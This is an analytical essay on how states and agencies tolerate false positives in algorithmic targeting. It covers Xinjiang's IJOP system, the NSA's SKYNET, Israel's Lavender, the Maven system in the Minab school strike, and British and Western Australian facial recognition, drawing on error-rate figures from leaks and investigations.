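The best record of what officials did with IJOP's flags is a secret bulletin from the Party command that ran the crackdown. The bulletin, number 14 in the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Mulvenon, who examined the leaked Chinese documents, said they matched the official templates for classified papers in every respect. China's government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

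During that week IJOP named 24,412 "suspicious persons". The bulletin gives these totals for what happened next:

| Outcome | People | Share of those named |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Not yet possible to detain | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

(In the English translation, the prefecture figures for people named and people under surveillance don't add up to these totals. Using the prefecture figures throughout would leave 567 people without an outcome, or 2.3%.)

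Checking cleared at most these 419 people, some of whom may instead have been dead or living elsewhere. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials found almost everyone the system identified worthy of detention or internment. That somewhat overstates the detentions, since officials detained two thirds of the people named, but it is right that few went free. Officials cleared at most 2.2% of the people named, excluding the 5,508 they couldn't yet detain. Even if everyone cleared was innocent, clearing them would raise a precision of 1% only to about 1.02%, far less than the reviewers in the worked example achieved.

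A low clearance rate among the people IJOP flagged could in principle mean that the system was very accurate, depending on what officials checked. If IJOP flagged a woman for receiving calls from abroad, a visit could confirm the calls, and the government may have needed nothing more, since it decided who counted as a target. These checks can find errors in the data, but they can't show whether the rule for flagging people was a good one.

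Bulletin No. 14 criticizes the quality of checking, but only because too many people had escaped it. Some had moved away, others used phones or identity documents in someone else's name, and in some cases the registered person had died. The Command called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and told the prefectures to pursue them. It thus treated a failed check as a reason for more suspicion, although a failed check normally leaves an investigator about as uncertain as before. The bulletin has no similar criticism about people whom officials might have detained by mistake.

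The bulletin makes an exception for people with standing, describing public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". A public official whose checks turned up no problem under the rules could settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee. Students could be let off with "criticism and education guidance". This fits the idea that false positives harm an institution more when the victims have someone to speak for them, although the authorities also sent some Uyghur officials to the camps for supposed disloyalty.

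Two other bulletins from the same month show how weak a suspicion could be. Bulletin No. 2 dealt with people from Xinjiang who had gone abroad. Those who still held Chinese citizenship and "for whom suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out" were to go into "concentrated education and training". Taken literally, this requires a precision barely above zero, and so a cost ratio close to zero. Bulletin No. 20 concerned Zapya, an app that lets phones exchange files without an internet connection. According to The Irish Times, the authorities counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users, of whom 32, or about one in 58,000, had joined terrorist organisations. Zapya use might still have helped as a first filter before other checks, but officials also gave it as a reason for sending people to camps.

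### The Aksu and Karakax lists

Those recorded reasons come from a spreadsheet called "List of IJOP Trainees", with over 2,000 names from part of Aksu prefecture. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to the broadcaster Radio Free Asia, and Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses it. Two experts on the repression in Xinjiang judged the list authentic. Uyghurs abroad also recognised 18 people on it as close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers appeared on a public blacklist kept by China's Supreme Court, and 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. The same source had supplied recordings with embedded coordinates inside a known camp.

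According to one entry, IJOP flagged "Ms. T" for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Other people were on the list for studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, travelling to Turkey or to another part of Xinjiang, or repeatedly switching off a phone. One man was listed for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and another for not paying rent on his land. One person was listed because someone else had used their lost identity card, which looks like an error. Some entries gave no specific conduct and described the detainee only as generally untrustworthy or as born after the 1980s.

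The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, or just over 200. Four in five of these people were on the list because a relative had downloaded or shared forbidden material or was in detention for terrorism or extremism. The authorities accused the remaining 40 or so, 2% of the list, of downloading or sharing such material themselves. In the list, they accused none of the 200 of committing, inciting, supporting or plotting violence. The list contains only people whom officials detained, so it doesn't show how many others they cleared. Each reason is only a sentence or two long, so the police may have known more than they wrote down, but they had a strong incentive to record any violent plot they found.

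In mid-2019 Human Rights Watch interviewed an official who had helped to operate IJOP. The official said that colleagues at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or joined riots. Then every locality received an arrest quota, "and so we began to arrest people randomly". They arrested drunkards, brawlers and people they thought lazy, and accused them of being extremists. When a quota exceeds the number of real targets, officials can meet it only by arresting other people, and here they chose those people largely without the software's help.

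When IJOP first went live, marking a person as suspicious was enough for local police to detain them, but later the official rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a farmer, officials would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they wrote on the form that everything was fine. They had too many tasks to do them seriously, and they were tired or perhaps had bad consciences. Reviewers who clear every flag are as useless for telling targets from innocents as reviewers who approve every flag. The forms also went back into IJOP as data, which would have worsened the command's information about its own system.

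A second leaked file shows how officials decided whom to release. *The Karakax List* (Zenz 2020) examines the file's records on 311 internees from Karakax county, all of whom had relatives abroad who had not returned, and matches 337 people in the document with other records. Officials eventually recommended release for 74.3% of the internees, or 87.5% counting those who only had to finish a minimum year of "study". They presumed guilt and weighed each detainee's behaviour, family and any "other issues" that had arisen, so the releases were mostly not corrections of false positives. Many of those released went into forced labour or remained under close watch, and the authorities could intern them again.

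### China's account, and what the records fit

China's government says there are no detention camps in Xinjiang. In 2019 its embassy in London described vocational centres where people learned Mandarin, job skills and the law to prevent terrorism. It said the centres fully guaranteed trainees' personal freedom and let them go home regularly. The embassy also said Xinjiang had suffered thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years after the measures began. The leaked camp manual, approved by the region's security chief, contradicts the description of the centres. It orders staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes during toilet breaks and keep people for at least a year.

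The claim about terrorism is harder to test, because the government controls information about violence in the region. Even if attacks did stop, that wouldn't show IJOP had identified the attackers. The government said in a March 2019 white paper that Xinjiang had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. If all of them had been in the camps, they would have made up at most 1.3% of a million internees.

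If officials really believed that the camps were schools, though, they would have seen little harm in a false positive, because an innocent detainee would merely have received an education. They could have accepted sending everyone, limited only by places and staff. The official's account partly fits this, since the authorities built more camps when they ran out of room. But the manual's precautions against escape make it hard to believe that the people in charge thought the detainees were losing nothing.

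Deliberate targeting of a group explains much of the evidence. Associated Press describes a scoring system that deducted points for being Uyghur. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu List is Uyghur, though Uyghurs are 80% of the local population. A selection that ignored ethnicity would have included about 400 other people. Most of the app's criteria don't mention ethnicity or religion, so the bias must have entered elsewhere, perhaps through the scores or the officials' own decisions. China's leadership probably supported the targeting, because the minister's speech published by ChinaFile suggests that President Xi Jinping knew about and backed the campaigns and the spending on more detention facilities.

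The authorities chose whom to detain within the targeted group, and IJOP helped them choose. One to two million internees would be roughly 8 to 15% of the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region, so targeting the group can't be the whole explanation. The authorities tolerated error in these choices. Missing records counted against people, officials could detain someone on a suspicion they couldn't rule out, and people were sent to the camps for what their relatives had downloaded. A government with any real concern for innocent Uyghurs could not have run the system this way.

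Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch calls predictive policing in Xinjiang "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. That describes the random arrests well, but it fits the regional command less well. If the command had wanted only a pretext, it would have had no reason to worry about unregistered phones or to chase 5,508 people missing from the camps. The different levels of government probably had different motives. The leadership had chosen a group to suppress, the command wanted to miss as few suspects in that group as possible, and local officials had quotas to fill.

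This seems to meet only part of the test that the bomb detectors failed. The command did count outcomes, and it told prefectures to respond more harshly to people with more tags or more serious ones, which is a crude way of using different thresholds for different punishments. But Bulletin No. 14 contains no estimate of how many detainees were harmless and no comparison with another method, so the command seems to have tolerated errors without knowing how many there were.

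Xinjiang is therefore a mixed case for the argument about early adoption. It strongly supports the claim that a repressive state will detain people on evidence that others would reject. It is weaker evidence about unreliable AI, because the known rules were very simple and the state needed an enormous amount of labour to make them work. One official described colleagues whose eyes were "so tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform.

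### Suppliers and language models

The state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) built IJOP. In January 2020 a procurement document showed that CETC had also built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. It is unclear how the authorities there used the system.

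Leaked emails have since revealed another supplier. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation* reports that Landasoft, a Chinese company, had been an agent for IBM's i2 police software. Landasoft copied i2 to build a predictive policing platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. The platform may have been part of IJOP or run alongside it. IBM says that it complied with all laws, sanctions and export controls. Sales of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after the first sanctions over Xinjiang, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the technology they once bought.

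Police are still buying surveillance equipment. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses procurement records to trace this equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the collection holds more than 300,000 records. Police bureaus are the main buyers, and they are acquiring AI that recognises people by their faces and other physical traits. The records are good evidence of what the police want, but they can't show how often the equipment misidentifies people.

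Chinese police and other officials have also begun to use language models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably with links to a government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people in this category. The proposal didn't define the category, so nobody could say whether a warning was wrong. ChatGPT helped only with the general proposal, and OpenAI banned the user but couldn't confirm that anyone had built the tool.

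In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it had banned another account, which it linked to an individual in Chinese law enforcement. CyberScoop reports that this user regularly had ChatGPT edit reports on "cyber special operations", which revealed a worldwide campaign to harass and silence critics of China. The model refused to plan propaganda against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the user's later prompts indicated that the operation had gone ahead. In both cases the users wanted help with planning and paperwork, and neither case shows a language model deciding whom the police should investigate.

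Automating even the paperwork would matter in a system like IJOP, where officials couldn't keep up with the flags. A new law on ethnic unity, in force since mid-2026, forbids parents to teach children ideas "not conducive to" that unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could realistically provide the labour to enforce so broad a law. That is a forecast, but the decision rule suggests why it is plausible. Software that reads messages and drafts reports reduces the work of handling each flag, which makes it worthwhile for the police to act on flags that are less likely to be correct. Officers would still have to make the arrests and guard the detainees.

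## Choosing targets in war: Pakistan, Gaza and Iran

Like Uyghurs, who can't vote out the government that put them in camps, people in Pakistan, Gaza and Iran can't vote out the American or Israeli government, and they have little chance of suing either one. If institutions tolerate errors mainly because the victims have no recourse, we would expect the armies and spy agencies of elected governments to tolerate errors abroad that police could not tolerate at home. The United States and Israel have both used software to pick out people or places of military interest. Leaks and press investigations give some idea of how often the two governments expected the software to be wrong.

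### SKYNET's search for couriers

In June 2012 analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, described an attempt to find al-Qaeda's couriers by how they used their phones. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces their leaked slides. The analysts had seven phones that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they wanted to find similar ones among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

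The analysts described each phone by about 80 features of its use and movements, rather than tracing calls to or from the known couriers. For example, couriers travelled more often than typical phone users in Pakistan. The simplest method averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by their similarity to the average. It worked badly, so the analysts tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees and combines their votes. Each tree sorts phones by a series of questions about their features. To test the method, the analysts left out one courier's phone at a time, trained the software on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checked how highly it ranked the omitted phone. They assumed that randomly chosen Pakistani phones belonged to innocent people.

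They then added more training data. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides give false-positive rates at a threshold where the software misses half of the couriers:

| Method | False-positive rate | Innocent phones flagged, out of 55 million | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
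|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Some press reports mix up the two random-forest rates, which differ by a factor of more than 20. Even the lower one is too high for the software to identify couriers by itself. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 200 and the software caught 100 of them, couriers would own 0.1% of the phones it flagged at the higher rate and 2.2% at the lower one. The analysts were encouraged that the top 500 phones included 21 that the NSA was already interested in, because 500 phones picked at random would have included fewer than one. However, the NSA's earlier interest in a phone doesn't prove that its owner was a courier.

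The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them, so his phone's movements could easily resemble a courier's. Like the shopping-mall alarm in Xinjiang, this may have been a wrong inference from accurate data.

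The error rates are also uncertain. With seven test phones, a measured miss rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA had too little training data, the data was unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate. The improvement to 0.008% may be partly circular, because the analysts kept the extra phones for their travel patterns. If they also tested on those phones, a program that looks for unusual travel was bound to do well.

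The NSA measured both kinds of error, though, and reported its results at a threshold that missed half the couriers to keep false positives low. An agency that saw almost no downside to wrongful flags would have wanted to catch more. This counts against the idea that security services don't care about false positives when they flag foreigners. It doesn't show concern for innocent Pakistanis, because even an agency completely indifferent to them would choose a strict threshold to avoid handling 11 million flags. The NSA may also have chosen the 50% miss rate just because it was convenient for comparing methods.

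The slides also don't show that anyone died because of SKYNET. They don't mention strikes, and the success they report is finding phones worth monitoring. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the software probably advised human analysts, who would make the decisions. But Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that the United States kills people based on metadata, the records of who called whom, when and where. So American forces used phone records to choose people to kill, but they may not have used SKYNET's scores. If a false positive leads only to a few hours of an analyst's attention, the person flagged loses some privacy, and many careful institutions would accept thousands of such errors to find a courier.

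### Lavender in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly used software of this kind to choose people to kill. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, is the main account. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets.

According to them, a program called Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to give almost all of them a score from 1 to 100. The score rated how likely a person was to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. Engineers trained the software on people the army already considered members, and it looked for the same features in everyone else. Abraham gives examples of such features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known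 militant and changing phones every few months, from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

The army used no single threshold to separate militants from civilians. The list peaked at about 37,000 names, but an officer told Abraham that the number kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The officer objected to these false positives partly because of the cost, saying it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on them. The army lowered that cost by saving its expensive precision bombs for senior commanders and using cheaper unguided ones on junior militants.

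About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then gave officers sweeping approval to use its lists. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. That would be 0.16% of Gaza's other residents, close to the false-positive rate of SKYNET's earlier random forest. Lavender's precision was far higher because its targets were much more common. A list of 37,000 is 1.6% of Gaza's population, whereas even 1,000 couriers would have been 0.002% of the phones in the NSA's search.

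A precision of 90% falls just short of the 90.9% that the court in the worked example required. But the 90% figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this officer didn't consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted flagging a civil defence worker as correct. The software also reportedly flagged relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned, all of which would be errors under any definition.

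Once the army had approved the lists, officers didn't have to examine why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. Spending an hour on each name would take more than 18 years of full-time work.

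Checking a target's sex can catch only one kind of mistake. If one in five of the people wrongly marked were women, removing them would raise precision from 90% to 91.8%. The check would not protect a male police officer or a man who shared a nickname with a militant. The officer who described the checks thought they added only a stamp of approval. In terms of the decision rule, the army had cut the effort of review to almost nothing by removing nearly everything that could have raised precision.

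The army often bombed marked men at home because they were easier to find there, and other people died with them. According to the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and as many as 100 for a commander. If nine in ten targets were militants and each strike killed its target and 20 civilians, only about 4% of the dead would be militants. Sometimes the army bombed a home when the target wasn't there, because nobody had checked again just before the strike.

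These limits reveal more than the 10% error rate does about how the army weighs killing a civilian against missing a militant. Someone who would kill 15 civilians to kill one junior militant values the militant's death at at least 15 civilian lives. To be consistent, that person should be willing to bomb a man alone in a field if the chance that he is a militant is above 1/16, or 6.3%. Lavender's reported precision was many times higher than that. The army might reject the comparison, since the law of war forbids attacks on civilians but allows some incidental civilian deaths if they aren't excessive compared with the military advantage. An army can therefore treat misidentifying a target as much worse than killing the target's neighbours. Still, the neighbours have no more recourse than someone the software marks by mistake.

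The Israeli army denies much of this. It told Abraham that its systems are only auxiliary tools for officers, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that attacking it is lawful. The army could have such a rule even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each target, so the denial and the testimony don't entirely conflict. But no outsider can check the error rate, the size of the sample or how many people died because Lavender marked them.

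Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In April 2024 The Guardian published details of a 2023 lecture in which an AI specialist from Unit 8200 described software that finds new members of a militant group by their resemblance to known ones, but added that people make the decisions. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, even when the targets were rank-and-file fighters. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said it had followed the law. The limits on civilian deaths are therefore considerably better supported than the figure for Lavender's errors.

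The officers describe a change in what the army would accept more than a breakthrough in software. Before the war, the army put only senior militants on its lists of people to kill in their homes, after long individual checks. Once the war began, it wanted to list every member of the armed wings. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," one officer said, explaining why they accepted the software's margin of error. This largely fits the argument about early adoption, except that the user is the army of an elected government. The war made missing a militant seem worse, so a system that may previously have been too crude quickly became acceptable.

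Pressure from above probably contributed too. Officers recalled superiors shouting for more targets, much as Soviet police chiefs had to find more enemies, although Abraham doesn't report a fixed quota.

### Maven and the Minab school

The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports in one program for planning attacks. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), it suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It worked with Claude, a language model whose maker, Anthropic, forbids its use in fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek, 2026) and 13,000 in the first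 month.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long people spent on each target, because both countries had prepared target lists in advance, and the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Analysts could have studied a fixed site for hours years earlier, so it mattered whether anyone checked it again before the strike.

On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and Iranian state media give 182. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it had its own entrances by early 2016. By 2017, Google Earth showed an outdoor play area.

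American databases still listed the site as military. Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in July that reports of the Pentagon's investigation suggest an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed. But the analyst's note didn't reach the people choosing targets, partly because the military's computer systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old target data with fresh images.

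So the original error was human and probably older than the AI system. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite images and a simple internet search would have found the school. That same month, investigators were still examining whether AI was at fault, and The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude didn't directly create targets.

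Later reports were less favourable to the software. In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

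These reports are compatible with the earlier ones, since Maven may have recommended the site because a database listed it as a naval base, and people in a hurry may have accepted the recommendation because they assumed someone had checked the database. There is no public evidence that an AI model examined an image of the school and mistook it for a base. Minab is therefore better evidence that software can pass on an old human error faster than people can catch it than that armies adopt AI that itself makes many errors, for which it is weak evidence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

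Maven makes errors of its own. Its accuracy at recognising objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures don't include a false-positive rate, and the software may have improved by 2026. They also have little to do with a fixed building that was already in a database. Still, the US military kept expanding its use of a system that it knew was worse than its own staff at a central task, presumably because the system was much faster.

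Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that databases carried alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes for "expediency", according to two sources, as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Such an alert is a crude estimate of reliability, because it shows that precision is lower than usual but not by how much. The commanders evidently thought a delay would be worse than whatever mistakes the old data would cause.

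The US military had also reduced its ability to notice such mistakes. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Schwartz, in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, cites an NPR report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had one person assigned to preventing civilian casualties when the war began. The United States was a democracy in both 2022 and 2025, and Iranians couldn't vote in its elections in either year. It seems to have become more tolerant of errors because different people were in charge, so a country's form of government isn't enough to predict how many errors its army will accept.

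The strike did have consequences for the institution that carried it out. Senators demanded the findings, and a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case more fully. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the underlying databases. The military also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

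None of this delayed adoption. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that in March, the month after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. The government has not formally accepted blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in November's midterm elections. Voters may therefore have punished the government for the war, but that is quite different from punishing the army for hitting a school.

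### What each institution knew about its errors

The test that the fake bomb detectors failed, whether the user measured its errors and then went ahead, gives very different results for these three systems:

| System | What the institution knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | Estimated rates of both errors, from seven couriers | Reported results at a strict threshold and sought better training data; later use unknown |
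| Lavender, according to six officers | About 10% of marked people were errors in a sample of several hundred | Approved the lists for bombing and reduced review to about 20 seconds |
| Maven in Iran | Accuracy at recognising objects in earlier tests, and alerts about old intelligence; no known error rate for the target list | Bypassed the alerts, then changed the system after Minab |

If the officers are right about Lavender, the Israeli army checked a sample, learned roughly how many people the software marked wrongly and accepted that error rate. This is a clearer case of deliberate tolerance than anything known from Xinjiang, where the command never seems to have checked how often its software was wrong. The difference may be partly legal, because an army with military lawyers needs some basis for calling a person a lawful target, and a 90% accuracy figure can provide one. A command that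 answers to no court has less reason to measure its false positives.

The comparison has limits because the systems served very different purposes. Israel used Lavender during a war against an armed group that had just killed about 1,200 people, whereas hardly anyone on the Aksu List had been accused of sharing violent material. An army can't apply a criminal court's standard to every person it shoots at, so some tolerance of error is normal in war. The 10% figure alone doesn't show that Israel accepted more errors than other armies do, and no comparable figure is public for lists compiled by human analysts without AI. If those lists were wrong 15% of the time, Lavender would have had a lower error rate, and the harm would have come from making the list so long and using it with so little checking.

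That missing comparison matters for Maven as well. The US military normally learns about its errors by assessing each notable strike in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike and found that the United States was responsible. In the third, they would have examined all the relevant images and intelligence, but according to Cohen, Central Command had not ordered it by early July. A US official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. Central Command let only a handful of officers see that investigation's findings while it continued bombing Iran. If the one confirmed school were the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would be 0.1%. Nobody outside the military can tell whether it was, and commanders who don't collect the evidence may not be able to tell either.

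## Police and immigration agencies in democracies

Most people whom British, American or Australian police flag can vote, hire a lawyer and talk to a newspaper. If this kind of recourse makes agencies careful, these police forces should be much more careful than an army abroad. Outsiders can also check more of what these forces do, because courts, inspectors and journalists obtain some of their records.

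### Britain's choice of threshold

British police use retrospective facial recognition to identify people in existing images, such as stills from a shop's security camera. The software compares a face with about 19 million photographs of people the police have detained, and returns those that score above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and then an investigating officer must review the results, and they must find other evidence before acting on a match.

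The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both kinds of error. The laboratory tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from acting agencies, and a database of about 180,000 photographs. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. The difficulty lay in searches for people who weren't in it, because any name the software returned was then wrong. The last column below assumes equal numbers of the two kinds of search and compares each threshold with the stricter one above it:

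| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | Wrong person returned, if not | Extra wrong results for each extra right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 65 |

A police force that knowingly lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 accepts about 21 more wrong results to find one more person, so it must consider a miss at least 21 times as bad as a false lead. The Home Office and police chiefs won't say which threshold they use, but the Home Office says the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches at the police's setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

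At 0.80, error rates varied widely by ethnicity and sex. Searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a wrong person 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men. Such an error harms the person wrongly picked from the database, not the person in the security footage, and the two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex.

Police chiefs learned of this bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to police chiefs' documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. At the 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office reports, the number with a possible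 match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percentage points of the correct matches, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were wrong. But real images are often blurred, and a blurred picture of the right person may score too low to pass a strict threshold, so the police may also have lost many correct leads. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, so it contains many more lookalikes. If every extra photograph carried the same small chance of a false match, an error rate of 0.2% in the laboratory would become about 19% in the full database.

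The police had measurements of both kinds of error, tried the stricter setting, disliked the result and returned to the looser one. They tolerated error deliberately, though the consequences of a flag are far milder than in Xinjiang or Gaza. A false lead in Britain is supposed to take an officer only a few minutes to check, and accepting 21 false leads to find one burglar isn't necessarily callous if those checks work.

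Inspectors reported on the checks in November 2026, at the Home Office's request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases this led to "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which also summarises the inspection, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% from before the threshold briefly went up. If officers acted without checking in one in a thousand of the searches that returned a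 match, they would do so about 216 times a year.

By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey. At least one has come to light since. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that his photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They now have a second photograph of him. The first wrongful arrest exposed him to the second, and people from heavily policed groups are more likely to be in the database.

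The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, was slow to find out about the bias because nobody told it. According to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, some 14 months after the police chiefs. By then the Home Office had bought a replacement that it says can run without significant bias, and planned to test it in 2026.

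### A camera that was usually right

Live facial recognition can be far more precise. From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked camera vans in public places and compared the faces of passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces over 100 deployments and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect, and police made 122 arrests.

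The force describes this as an error rate of 0.00065%, but Bot Mutiny reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. That figure is roughly the false-positive rate, about one in 153,000. Precision was 96.9%, high enough even for the court in the worked example, although fewer than one in 4,800 of the faces scanned produced a correct alert.

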